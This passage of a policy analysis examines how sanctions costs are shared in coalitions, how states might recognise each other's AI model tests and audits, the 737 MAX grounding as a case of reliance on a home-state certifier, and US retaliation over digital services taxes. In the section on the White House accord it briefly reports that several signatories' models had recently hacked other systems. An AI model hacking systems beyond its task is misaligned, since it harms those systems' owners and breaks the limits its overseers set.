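A majority vote can stop an exposed state from blocking a measure, but that state still bears the cost. *Brothers in Arms* (Chowdhry, Hinz and colleagues, 2023) estimates how unequally the costs of sanctions fell within two coalitions, the 36 countries that sanctioned Iran in 2012 and the 37 that sanctioned Russia in 2014.

They first used trade records to estimate how much the sanctions had reduced trade in each industry, allowing for other changes in the countries' economies. They converted each reduction into the rise in trade costs that would have caused it. They entered these higher costs into a model of the world economy with 141 countries or regions and 65 industries. In the model, buyers choose the cheapest supplier, and industries buy materials from one another. Wages and prices adjust until supply matches demand. A country's loss is the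 resulting fall in its real consumption.

The researchers could then change the membership of each coalition or the severity of its measures.

| Coalition and measures | Iran's loss | Russia's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Actual coalition, actual measures | 1.90% | 1.44% |
| Actual coalition plus China, actual measures | 3.33% | 1.76% |
| All countries, actual measures | 4.88% | 2.49% |
| Actual coalition, complete embargo | 4.04% | 8.81% |
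| All countries, complete embargo | 13.2% | 15.24% |

In the case of Iran, adding every other country to the sanctions coalition would have done slightly more damage than a complete embargo by its existing members. In the case of Russia, stricter measures would have done far more damage than new members, because the 2014 sanctions had largely spared oil and gas. A coalition with mild measures may therefore gain more by strengthening them than by paying reluctant states to join, as long as its existing members stay.

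Chowdhry and colleagues also looked for the coalition that would do the most damage for each dollar its members lost. They started with the most efficient country and added others one at a time until the target's loss matched what the actual coalition had caused. For Iran, this would have taken ten countries, including China and Russia. For Russia, it would have taken 43, more than were in the actual coalition.

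To measure the value of acting together, the study compared the damage from each member's sanctions when it imposed them alone and when it joined after all the other members. On average, a member's sanctions did 20.2% more damage to Iran and 12% more to Russia when it joined last, because the target had fewer other places to trade. These figures describe only the last member to join, so they probably overstate how much cooperation increased the coalition's total effect.

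Acting together lowered the members' own losses by 4.5% on average in the Russian case but raised them by about 15% in the Iranian case. With fewer buyers, Russia had to accept lower prices and wages, which made its remaining exports cheaper for the coalition. Members also produced many of the affected goods themselves, so some of their companies gained customers. But the coalition had stopped buying Iranian oil altogether, so it could not benefit from a lower Iranian price, and its members competed for the same replacement supplies. Norway, an oil exporter, gained from the higher prices.

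An AI coalition could face either situation. If its members had several good local models to switch to, acting together might help their own developers. If they all switched to the same two foreign rivals, and those rivals had little spare computing capacity, prices could rise as they did for oil. A state home to one of the rivals would then be in Norway's position and might favour strict measures for commercial reasons.

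### Payments that would equalise the losses

The researchers calculated what members would have to pay one another for each to lose the same percentage of its real income. Suppose one country has an income of 1,000 and loses 2, and another has an income of 100 and loses 3. Together they lose 5 out of 1,100, or about 0.45%. For each to lose that percentage, the larger country would pay the smaller one about 2.5. The full model also accounts for how sanctions affect prices.

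For the sanctions against Russia, the payments would total $4.9 billion, with a standard error of $1.8 billion, so the true figure could be quite different. Lithuania would receive the equivalent of 0.65% of its GDP, Estonia 0.38% and Latvia 0.31%. DIW Berlin's *Sanctions against Russia in 2014 had an effect* (2024) explains that small neighbours are hit hardest because they lose a relatively large number of export opportunities.

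Of the two published totals for Iran, $2.9 billion and $591 million, the larger is the better one to use. The smaller comes from the first draft, by Chowdhry, Hinz and colleagues (2022). The 2023 revision gives $2.9 billion, as does *The value of coalitions*, the summary published by the journal Economic Policy. The University of Würzburg's press release, *New Study Reveals the Costs of Sanctions* (2024), repeated the $591 million when the article appeared in that journal (Chowdhry, Hinz and colleagues, 2024). But it also puts American payments for both cases at $4.4 billion, which matches the 2023 revision, where the United States pays almost $1.7 billion for Iran alone. One country cannot pay $1.7 billion into a fund of $591 million, so the press release almost certainly mixed old and new results.

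The revision also changed other results. In the 2022 draft, acting together reduced members' own losses in both cases and increased Iran's loss by only 4.5%. In the revised version, acting together still increased the target's loss, but it no longer reduced members' own losses in both cases. Both estimates depend enough on the method that a government should be cautious about basing a payment on either.

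Sharing losses equally can also leave a coalition unstable. DIW Berlin quotes Joschka Wanner, one of the researchers, as saying that burden-sharing could make coalitions more stable and encourage other countries to join. In the four-state example, this would depend on how much the states paid D. The states' costs of 2, 6, 15 and 40 add up to 63. If their economies were the same size, each would bear 15.75 under equal sharing. D would receive 24.25, well above the 15 it needs to meet its participation condition. But A and B would each bear more than the 10 they gain from membership, so both would do better to leave. Paying D only the 15 it needs would spread the losses less equally, but the coalition would be more likely to last.

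The largest losers also do not always want the most help or the weakest measures. Lithuania had the greatest relative need for compensation in the 2014 simulation. Yet in July 2026 its foreign minister, Kęstutis Budrys, criticised the concessions in the 21st package, according to LRT's *Lithuanian FM slams concessions in latest Russia sanctions round* (2026). He complained that members' economic interests were increasingly driving sanctions policy. Lithuania borders Russian territory and probably values the sanctions' success much more than Greece does.

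A coalition against an American developer would probably also have to do without American money. The United States would pay more than half of each fund in the two simulations, and it would be unlikely to compensate other states for acting against its own company. Britain and Canada were also major contributors in both simulations, as was Japan in the Russian case, but they would have to replace the American share while facing possible retaliation.

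### Why the model fits AI services poorly

The trade model covers services as well as goods, but it was built to study trade between countries and contains no individual companies. Its data include only one average effect of sanctions for all services, from transport to software. Its markets are perfectly competitive, so no supplier can make large profits by controlling a scarce product. By contrast, a few companies supply the most capable AI models. Developing one costs billions before the first sale, while serving another customer costs comparatively little. Losing a customer can therefore hurt a developer more than the trade model would predict, unless the developer can sell the freed computing capacity to someone else.

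Trade records also miss much of what a state would lose. A free chatbot may be useful to millions of people without producing any sales. Companies often buy AI through a cloud provider, which may record the sale in a different country from the one where employees use the AI. The model also leaves out investors, because labour is its only basic factor of production, so it would show no loss for Abu Dhabi if a penalty reduced the value of the shares MGX holds.

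The simulations also leave out the adjustment period, since they compare the economy before sanctions with the economy after everyone has adjusted. A hospital that loses its AI software may suffer most of the harm before it has installed a replacement. The formula for the cost of losing each tie is cruder, but it is probably more useful for a dispute over AI because it has separate terms for yearly value and replacement time. The trade model still helps identify which questions to ask, especially whether members will compete for the same replacement.

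### Compensation in practice

Chowdhry and colleagues accept that governments would struggle to set up direct payments on this scale. Members of an AI coalition could instead reduce an exposed state's cost before it arises. In the earlier example, suddenly losing their AI software would cost a country's hospitals $190 million, made up of $150 million in gains lost over eighteen months and $40 million to switch software.

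**Shared computing capacity.** A member with spare data-centre capacity could run an open-weight model, or one licensed from a rival developer, for users in the exposed state. This could restore basic services within weeks, although the hospitals would still have to adapt their software and check that the substitute was safe. Capacity could run short if every member needed it at once, so the agreement should reserve an amount for each state and put essential services first. The lender also needs to promise not to withdraw the capacity over an unrelated dispute.

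**Replacement contracts.** Members could jointly negotiate contracts with other suppliers before any incident, paying a fee for the right to buy at a fixed price. If this cut the hospitals' replacement time from eighteen months to six, their loss would fall from $190 million to $90 million, or to $50 million if the coalition also paid the switching cost. The replacement supplier should preferably be based outside the developer's home state, so that one export restriction could not cut off both the developer and the replacement.

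**Phased entry.** An exposed state could join immediately but apply the most expensive measures later. If the hospitals had eighteen months' notice and could use the old software while installing its replacement, they would pay only the $40 million switching cost. The 21st Russia package also delays some measures. Its deadlines run until March 2028, according to Skadden's *EU Adopts 21st Russia Sanctions Package* (2026), and its ban on dealings with the Kulevi refinery in Georgia starts after six months so that the refinery can find other oil. However, the developer keeps its sales in the meantime and may expect the state to change its mind. Members should therefore commit to all the dates at the start, while the incident still has public attention. Delay is unsuitable if the model is dangerous enough to need immediate withdrawal.

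Some users cannot switch by any realistic deadline, and a temporary exemption for them may be better than losing their state's participation altogether. The Greek exemption covers only contracts from before 24 February 2022, and companies cannot transfer more than they did in 2025, according to Agence Europe. Companies also have to report their transfers every quarter. An AI agreement could similarly exempt hospitals' existing contracts, cap their use at its current level and exclude new customers.

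The rule for renewal may matter more than the length of the exemption. Reuters (2026), citing diplomats, reported that the Greek exemption would renew automatically. Agence Europe reported that governments would decide unanimously each year whether to keep it. After the adoption, the Commission said only that the exemption lasts a year and is subject to renewal. Greece can keep the exemption for as long as it wants if renewal is automatic and ending it takes unanimity, but any of the other 26 governments can end it if keeping it takes unanimity.

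## Recognising each other's tests and findings

Governments can also save time and money on a joint response through mutual recognition, an agreement to accept each other's tests, certificates or findings without repeating them. If British testers had examined a model, Canada could rely on their results instead of spending months testing the model itself. But Canada would depend on Britain's competence and honesty, even when Britain stood to lose money from an unfavourable result.

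### Four things to recognise

States can recognise each other's test results, certificates, findings of breach or orders. A test result might be that a model helped with a cyberattack 12 of the 1,000 times testers asked it to.

| What a state recognises | Example | What it has to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Test result | The model helped 12 times in 1,000 | The method, the testers and the version they tested |
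| Certificate | The model is within the limit of 20 in 1,000 | All of that, plus the limit and the checks on later updates |
| Finding of breach | The developer broke its duty to reduce the risk | All of that, plus the law and the fairness of the procedure |
| Order | The developer must withdraw the model | All of that, plus the remedy and the cost of enforcing it |

Each step down the table is harder to agree on because the recognising state gives up another decision. A state with a limit of 5 in 1,000 could accept the test result and still reject the certificate. A finding of breach is harder to accept because laws define harm differently. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison by Gomez and others, which found that the main categories in California's frontier AI law, "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents", have no direct counterpart in the EU's AI Act. A Californian finding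 would therefore not settle whether the developer had also broken European law.

Orders are the hardest to recognise, because courts in many countries traditionally refuse to enforce another state's penalties. Recognising orders also costs the most. In the four-state example, D could accept a partner's test result for almost nothing, but enforcing a strict order would cost it 40. A state can copy an order without recognising it. Malaysia blocked Grok a day after Indonesia did, but it used its own powers and lifted the block when it chose.

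### How product agreements work

The EU and the United States signed a conventional recognition agreement in 1998. It covers conformity assessment, which means checking that a product meets the rules of the market where a company wants to sell it. The original six sections dealt with telecoms equipment, electromagnetic interference, electrical safety, pleasure boats, medical devices and inspections of drug factories.

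Suppose a German company wants to sell a radio in the United States. Germany designates a local laboratory as competent, and a joint committee of European and American officials puts it on a list. The laboratory tests the radio against American rules, and American regulators accept the result. Neither side has to adopt the other's standards. Either side can challenge a laboratory's competence, and regulators can still take a dangerous product off the market.

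Even this modest arrangement had trouble. The US workplace safety agency insisted on approving European laboratories under its own programme, so the section on electrical safety never worked as intended. The section on drug factories stalled until the two sides rewrote it in 2017. The US Food and Drug Administration then assessed the EU's national inspectorates one by one and accepted the last of the 28 in July 2019, 21 years after the agreement was first signed.

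An agreement on AI models would probably be harder still. Two good laboratories testing the same radio should get much the same results, but a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next and its developer can update it overnight.

The AI Act allows for such agreements. Under the European Commission's *Article 39*, an assessment body outside the EU may do the work of a European one if its country has an agreement with the EU. The body must meet the same requirements as European bodies or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 39* quotes the accompanying recital, which bases this arrangement on the EU's commitments under World Trade Organization rules on technical barriers to trade.

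But the article is in the Act's chapter on high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants. The separate chapter on general-purpose models requires no certificate from an outside body, so there is none to recognise for a model like Claude or GPT. Even for high-risk systems, the certificates may be a weak basis for trust. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues argue in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that the Act borrows too much from older product laws, so it does not adequately consider risks specific to AI, and some of its procedures may not suit AI systems.

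### Certifying states instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that states recognise one another's whole system of AI regulation. A new International AI Organization would certify states and leave national regulators to inspect companies.

Under the scheme, each state would license frontier models, the companies that train them and large data centres. The proposal's example thresholds are 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations for a model, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and 1,000 specialised chips for a data centre. The organisation would set minimum standards with national regulators, then check whether each state had put them into law and could enforce them.

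Members would enforce certification through trade restrictions. They would ban imports of products that used AI from uncertified states, and could also stop exporting chips to those states. Under a stricter version, a state would have to impose these restrictions to be certified itself. Punishing a state that breaks an agreement normally takes political effort, which each member would rather leave to the others. The stricter version would make punishment the default, so members would have to make an effort to avoid it.

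Other industries already do some of this. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) checks whether other countries supervise their airlines to international standards, and can bar the airlines of those that don't. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, publicly lists countries with weak controls. Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. They add that it is hard to measure whether money laundering has fallen.

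The proposal has advantages for states with unequal commercial ties to AI developers. A small state could ask the organisation to monitor companies on its behalf, which would cost less than building its own agency. A home state could keep its developers' technical secrets from foreign inspectors, because only its own regulator would examine those developers.

The second attraction is also the weak point, because other states would see a developer mainly through a regulator whose government had the most to lose from strict enforcement. If the American regulator were lenient, the organisation could refuse to certify the United States. Members would then have to stop importing products that used any American AI, including models from developers that had done nothing wrong. In the four-state example, D already lost more than it gained from strict measures against one developer. Few governments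 would accept a much larger loss, so the United States could reasonably expect to keep its certificate.

Trager and colleagues warn that the departure of a key state could set off further exits that weaken or end the agreement. They also note that powerful states' interests diverge more over AI than over aviation or nuclear power. One of their suggestions is to reserve board seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology. This might persuade home states to join, but it would also give them more influence over their own certification.

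### The Boeing 737 MAX

The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 shows what can happen when other states stop trusting a powerful home state's certifier. One MAX had crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

Most authorities had relied heavily on the FAA, which certifies American aircraft. EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, built on American work when it approved the MAX in 2017. The FAA had let Boeing do part of the certification on its behalf, so a passenger in Jakarta or Berlin depended partly on the manufacturer's own checks. Investigators later concluded that Boeing and the FAA had favoured cheaper solutions, which led to the flawed flight-control software behind both crashes. Brazil had been more careful. It required extra pilot training on the software, disregarding an American report that required none,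 according to the Los Angeles Times' *Across the globe, a question of air safety* (2019).

The following table gives the order in which some authorities acted. The aircraft counts come from PaxEx.Aero (2019), except the approximate figures for Canada and the United States.

| Authority | Grounded or banned the MAX in 2019 | MAX aircraft affected | Cleared it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 11 March | 93 | December 2021; flights resumed in January 2023 |
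| Indonesia | 11 March | 11 | December 2021 |
| Singapore | 12 March | 6 | September 2021 |
| Australia | 12 March | 0 | February 2021 |
| Britain | 12 March | At least 6 | January 2021 |
| European Union | 12 March | 33, including some British aircraft | January 2021 |
| Canada | 13 March | About 40 | January 2021 |
| United States | 13 March | About 70 | November 2020 |

The Los Angeles Times' *Why was the FAA so late to deplane from Boeing's 737 Max?* (2019) reports that regulators in 51 other countries barred the 737 Max before the FAA did. They acted in parallel. Daniel Elwell, who then led the FAA, told Congress that regulators collaborated 99% of the time but had not done so between the Sunday of the crash and the Wednesday (Claims Journal, 2019).

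Fleet size does not explain the order in which countries grounded the MAX. China had the world's largest fleet and acted first. Australia's airlines had none, so its ban barely affected them, yet it acted a day later. Canada and the United States had large fleets and acted last, which fits the idea that commercial exposure delays action, but China is a big exception.

Commercial rivalry fits China better. China was developing an airliner, the C919, to compete with the MAX, and Fortune (2019) quoted an American analyst who thought China wanted its regulator to have a standing similar to the FAA's. But Li Jian, a senior Chinese official, cited safety, saying that Boeing and the FAA had not satisfactorily answered China's questions about the software after the first crash. The rivalry explanation also fits Europe poorly, because some European regulators still defended the American decision on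 the morning of 12 March even though Airbus, Boeing's main competitor, is European.

Reliance on the FAA better explains when Europe and Canada grounded the aircraft. European officials told the Los Angeles Times that they traditionally looked to the FAA for guidance on American aircraft. They changed their position within hours, partly because satellite data suggested that the two crashes were similar. Canada's transport minister also cited this evidence when he reversed his decision to keep the aircraft flying, and he denied that Washington had pressured him. He was probably under pressure at home, because eighteen Canadians had died in the second crash (DW, *Boeing grounds entire 737 MAX fleet*, 2019).

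Boeing was the largest US exporter, so it is natural to suspect that commercial interest delayed the FAA's grounding of the MAX. But regulators also disagreed about how much evidence they needed. The Points Guy notes that EASA and Britain grounded the MAX as a precaution while admitting that they did not know the cause. The FAA waited for data linking the crashes. Aviation Week's *US, under pressure, grounds MAX* defended the FAA for stressing how little anyone knew, and was sceptical of Canada's new information. The dates alone are not enough to tell whether the FAA delayed because of commercial interest or because it required more evidence.

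The loss of trust lasted much longer than the three days of disagreement. In 2013, most foreign regulators followed the FAA when it grounded Boeing's 787 over battery faults. Reuters' *As regulators prepare to weigh in on 737 MAX* described how, when the FAA cleared the MAX on 18 November 2020, others held off and checked its work themselves. Brazil took a week, while Canada and Europe took about two months and added requirements of their own. China took over a year, although its airlines had the largest fleet waiting to fly. Its safety concerns and its poor relations with Washington may both have contributed.

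The comparison with AI holds best for the chain of reliance, because a state that accepts an American assessment may be depending on the developer's own information. It holds less well for the speed of the response, because aviation authorities could all ban an aircraft from their airspace within a day and few AI regulators have a similar power. Nobody could dispute that the crashes had happened, and investigators could compare the flight paths, but an AI model might cause harm in one country without leaving clear evidence that it was dangerous elsewhere.

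### Joint tests by AI institutes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is the closest thing to a shared testing system for AI. Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States formed it in November 2024 under another name. Its members have published three joint tests. The first was a pilot by the American, British and Singaporean institutes in November 2024. The second, in February 2025, covered several languages and cybersecurity. The third, in July 2025, tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyberattacks.

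*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined what each institute did in these exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the answers. In the multilingual test, Singapore ran the models in all ten languages on its own platform. Kenya's institute assessed the Kiswahili answers and later designed new tasks on fraud and phishing for the agent test, but the published reports do not record it running a model in any exercise. They do not record Canada running one either, so national income alone does not explain the difference. The reports also do not show whether either institute wanted a larger role.

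An institute that only marks answers cannot check how another institute produced them. Adan and colleagues note that automated scoring in the agent test was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A result good enough for Britain might therefore be a poor guide to how the same model behaves in Kenya.

The United States did not take part in the third test, and Adan and colleagues found no later test. The American institute has stayed in the network, but NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses it, wrote in February that the institute would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" there. That is normal for a government body, but it is still a reason for partners to want their own check on tests of American models.

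The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guide to good practice in July 2026, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). The guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), explains how to make results comparable. Testers should use the same scoring rules for every model. They may adapt their instructions to each model to find the most it can do, because instructions that suit one model may hide another's abilities. They should record each change and compare a sample of automated scores with human judgements.

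The guide would help states recognise simple test results, but it does not cover how to interpret them. It also excludes tests of agents, of safeguards, and of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, which are the tests that matter most for incidents like the intrusions of summer 2026. Members plan to work on agents next.

Secrecy is another obstacle. A state can check a partner's result more easily if it can see the test questions, but developers may train their models on questions that circulate widely. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with the American institute and keeps private for this reason. Canada's institute recommends publishing a test's purpose and methods while withholding dangerous details. Governments that recognised each other's results could go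 further and exchange the questions confidentially.

Pairs of institutes can agree to work together more closely than the network does. Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 to cooperate on testing, and later that year their institutes published joint reports on an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model. But the agreement did not guarantee access, as Britain discovered in September 2026 when the US government asked developers to withhold new models. Britain's agreement with Australia does not guarantee access either, since neither country is home to the main developers.

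Other governments would also find it hard to recognise US tests. In August 2026, the Cato Institute (2026), a US libertarian think tank, criticised a planned US framework for testing frontier models because the government would not disclose its criteria, its evaluators or its reasoning. Allied governments might get more information in private, but if they did not, they would have to accept the conclusion without being able to check the test.

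### Outside audits under the White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence may soon provide a new source of evidence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team that checks this monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The monitoring should cover the risk of a model hacking other systems, which several of the signatories' models had recently done.

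On 3 December the companies agreed dates with the White House, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for setting up internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place; aim for the board committee to meet and review compliance |

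The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding". Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the event but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times article *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Both companies supply computing power to developers that did sign.

Other states could not safely rely on these audits as they stand. The accord sets no single testing method and appoints no common auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Two companies could therefore pass audits of very different difficulty. The auditors report to the company's board committee, and the published terms give foreign governments no right to see their reports. An audit might also show that a company followed its own procedures but not that its model was safe.

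The auditors' independence is uncertain too. WUSF's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR, describes potential conflicts of interest and an uneven balance of power between evaluators and the companies they assess. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often have limited access, information and time. Even a well-run test may not predict much. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that results are hard to apply outside the specific settings tested.

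Governments could still make the audits useful by setting conditions on what they buy. A group of host states could agree to buy only from companies that give them the full report in confidence, use an auditor from an agreed list and let the auditor test unreleased models. Signatories might accept these terms more readily than separate inspections by each government.

American state law may provide a better basis from 2028. Illinois will then require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The EU's code of practice already requires signatories to give qualified outside evaluators adequate access, information and time. Neither obliges foreign governments to accept the results, but both produce evidence that those governments could ask to use.

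### One tester or several

The main benefit of recognition is less duplication. Suppose a thorough test of a model costs $3 million and has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous fault. Ten states would spend $30 million if each did its own test. If all ten relied on one tester, they would spend $3 million but share its 20% chance of missing the fault. Two independent testers would cost $6 million, and the chance that both missed the fault would be 4%.

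Now suppose the single tester belongs to the developer's home state, and commercial pressure raises its chance of missing the fault to 50%. All ten states would face that higher risk, including those with no commercial tie to the developer. Adding one independent tester with the original 20% error rate would reduce the risk to 10%. A coalition therefore gains most from a second tester when its main tester is the member most exposed to commercial pressure.

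The calculation assumes that the testers make unrelated mistakes. If both used the same questions, or both saw only the public version of a model, they would tend to miss the same faults. Two testers could also raise more false alarms than one. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, defend overlapping efforts more generally, because a network of several bodies can keep working when one fails. They argue against putting AI governance under one central body, but they do not discuss recognising tests.

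Recognition could also let small states take part in decisions that they would otherwise lack the resources to join. But receiving results does not in itself enable a state to challenge them. Adan and colleagues also studied twelve African evaluation projects, only two of which gave their African researchers a high degree of independence. In both, the researchers controlled the design of the test and the resources for running it. One used its university hardware and some rented computing, with no outside funding. A small state might therefore do better to run one cheap test well, perhaps in its own language, and exchange the results for those of larger partners. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant in a joint test have direct access to the models and lead at least one part.

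### Safeguards against a lenient certifier

The home state's testers could audit a developer jointly with a team from a state that has little commercial exposure to it. Each team would choose some of the tests, see all the records and publish its own conclusion if the two disagreed. The home state would still control much of the access, but it could not present its own view as the joint result. Members could use the exposure estimates they had already exchanged to help choose the second team.

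Any member with new evidence should be able to demand a review of a finding within a fixed time, such as 30 days. A major update to the model should also be grounds for review, because the earlier test examined a different product. There is a precedent in data protection, where the European Data Protection Board can overrule a lead authority's draft decision. An AI agreement would also need to let members reopen a favourable finding after it was final, because a dangerous ability may be discovered only once people use the model.

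**Automatic suspension.** Recognition could lapse if the developer refused access, if a serious incident occurred or if the certifier failed to answer a partner's questions. This would suspend members' duty to accept the certificate, and each would decide for itself whether to restrict the product. The 737 MAX shows why a deadline for answers would help. Its two crashes were more than four months apart. If China had sent its questions by the end of 2018 under a rule allowing 60 days for a satisfactory answer, recognition would have lapsed before the second crash. Other authorities might still have let the aircraft fly, but they would have had to decide that themselves.

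A rival could abuse such a rule by declaring every answer unsatisfactory. China had a competing airliner in development, and a state with its own AI developer could have the same motive. The agreement could therefore require two members to support a suspension, including at least one that has no competing developer. After a serious incident, the suspension should start without a vote, because the members most dependent on the developer would have the strongest reasons to delay the vote.

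## Retaliation by the developer's home state

A home state can stop a joint response by persuading one or two important members of the coalition to leave. The longest record of such pressure concerns digital services taxes, which governments charge on large online companies' revenue from local users. Britain and around 30 other countries have introduced these taxes over the last decade, according to TaxWatch (2025), and the United States has opposed them since 2019.

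The comparison with AI is imperfect. A tax brings in money every year, so a government has more reason to defend it than to defend a measure that costs it business. Washington can also more easily call a tax unfair, because it is not a response to misconduct. But the companies that pay it include Google, Meta and Amazon, which also develop AI, and the US government could use the same threats to protect them in an AI case.

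### How a home state divides a coalition

The member most dependent on trade with the home state is the obvious target for retaliation. Canada sent 72% of its goods exports to the United States in 2025, according to Financial Express' *What is holding up US-Canada trade deal?*. Canada dropped its digital services tax two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over the tax.

A home state can also offer some members better terms than others. On 25 November 2026 the US Trade Representative proposed new tariffs on 14 economies, with separate terms for each. The rates below are from Crowell & Moring's *USTR Proposes New Section 301 Tariffs On 14 Economies* (2026).

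| Economy | Proposed tariff | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 15% | Up to 20% if Washington finds its commitments unsatisfactory |
| Japan | Up to 15% | Up to 20% on the same condition |
| South Korea | Up to 15% | Up to 25% on the same condition |
| Taiwan | Up to 15% | Up to 25% on the same condition |
| Singapore | Up to 20% | 10% if it reaches a trade agreement |

The official reason for the tariffs is excess manufacturing capacity, not AI, and they have not taken effect. But they show how much the pressure could differ between members of a coalition. South Korea would risk tariffs ten percentage points higher if it displeased Washington, and the EU would risk five. Singapore could lower its rate by ten points by making a deal, and Britain is not on the list.

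The home state can also link the dispute to something the other state values more. In September 2024, while running for vice-president, JD Vance suggested that American support for NATO should depend on Europe's respect for free speech online. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and export controls against countries that taxed or regulated American technology companies (Coates, 2026, *Trump threatens "big tariff" on UK over digital tax*). Access to AI models could serve the same purpose, as Britain found when Washington asked developers to withhold new models from British testers.

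The US government has also pressed Britain not to align closely with the EU. In September 2026 the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, complained that Britain was choosing "Brussels over America" by following European product rules, according to The Irish Times' *US says Britain not taking advantage of Brexit* (2026). A British minister who joined the EU in a case against an American developer could expect the same complaint.

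Retaliation often hurts industries that have nothing to do with the dispute. The United States has proposed a 10% tariff on Brazilian aircraft, partly over Brazil's rules on digital trade and payments, according to Braumiller Group's *Proposed Section 301 Tariffs May Affect 15 Economies* (2026). British business groups warned in June that a dispute over technology companies could cost manufacturers billions, as Koopman (2026) reports in *UK firms ‘bracing for change’ as Trump revives tariff threat*. Such threats give manufacturers a reason to lobby against a measure they might otherwise have ignored.

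### Why a threat alone can be enough

Britain's digital services tax raised £944 million in the 2025–26 financial year, according to Brussels Signal (2026). ABC News' *Trump threatens 100% tax on European imports* (2026) reports that on 26 June 2026 Trump threatened a 100% tariff on all goods from any country that imposed such a tax, and said the tariff would override existing trade deals. If the tariff would cost Britain £10 billion a year and only money mattered, Britain should drop the tax once it thought the chance of Trump imposing the tariff was above about 9.4%.

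If Britain gave way, the United States would have lost nothing by making the threat. Imposing the tariff would raise prices for Americans and invite retaliation, so a home state would much rather have a threat succeed than carry it out. A list of the tariffs it has imposed therefore understates its influence, since the list omits both the threats that succeeded and the governments that never proposed a tax because they expected to be threatened.

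People disagree about how seriously to take the threat of retaliation. Herzfeld (2026), in *Mocking Up the Digital Services Tax War Games*, asks how realistic it is, given that digital services taxes affect few companies and have low rates. The Spectator Australia replies that Trump had just imposed 100% tariffs on drones and generic medicines with little warning.

US law makes it harder to impose an immediate 100% tariff. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs Trump had imposed under emergency powers. The main replacement, Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, requires an investigation, public comment and a hearing, as Hunton's *USTR’s New Proposed Section 301 Tariffs Effectively Recreate IEEPA Tariffs* explains. Section 338 of the Tariff Act of 1930 is faster but allows tariffs of no more than 50%. On 20 July 2026 Trump announced tariffs at that rate on some Canadian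 goods, and they took effect on 22 August. A threatened government might therefore have about a month to respond.

The calculation also leaves out future disputes. A government that gives way may face more demands, because it has shown that threats work.

### What happened to the digital services taxes

The first round of US action against digital services taxes ended in a truce. The United States investigated France's tax in 2019 and those of six other countries in 2020, according to WilmerHale's *USTR Terminates Section 301 Actions On Digital Services Taxes*. In each case it decided on an extra 25% duty on selected goods but suspended it to allow negotiations. Under a joint agreement reached in October 2021, the United States dropped the duties, and Austria, Britain, France, Italy and Spain could keep their taxes until a new worldwide system for taxing multinationals took effect. Turkey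 and India settled soon afterwards. The worldwide system never took effect, so the taxes stayed.

| State | Rate when introduced | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| France, Italy, Spain | 3% | In force in April 2026 |
| Austria | 5%, on online advertising | In force in 2025 |
| Turkey | 7.5% | In force in 2025 |
| Britain | 2% | In force in September 2026, though the government had signalled it might reconsider |
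| India | 6% on online advertising, 2% on other online sales | Abolished in 2024 and 2025 |
| Canada | 3% | Withdrawn before the first payment; repealed in March 2026 |

The first payments of Canada's digital services tax were due on 30 June 2025. Trump broke off trade talks on 27 June, and on 29 June the Canadian government said it would withdraw the tax to advance the negotiations. Department of Finance Canada's *Canada rescinds digital services tax to advance broader trade negotiations* (2025) states that the two countries' leaders would aim for a deal by 21 July.

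They missed that date. The Government of Canada's *Digital Services Tax Act* (2024) records that Parliament did not repeal the law until 26 March 2026, so for nine months Canada could still have threatened to revive the tax. It then gave up that option without a deal. In June 2026 it also dropped a requirement for streaming companies to help pay for Canadian content. The next month Greer said the administration would give Canada no credit for its concessions, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada’s concessions have meant little to Trump administration* (2026).

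Talks failed again in August. Prime Minister Carney said one reason was that Washington still objected to Canada's streaming law, as Karadeglija (2026) reports in *Carney says he won't backtrack on digital services tax, streamers' CanCon payments*. After the new US tariffs took effect, Canada imposed tariffs on C$27.6 billion of American goods. Trump and Carney met in November without reaching an agreement.

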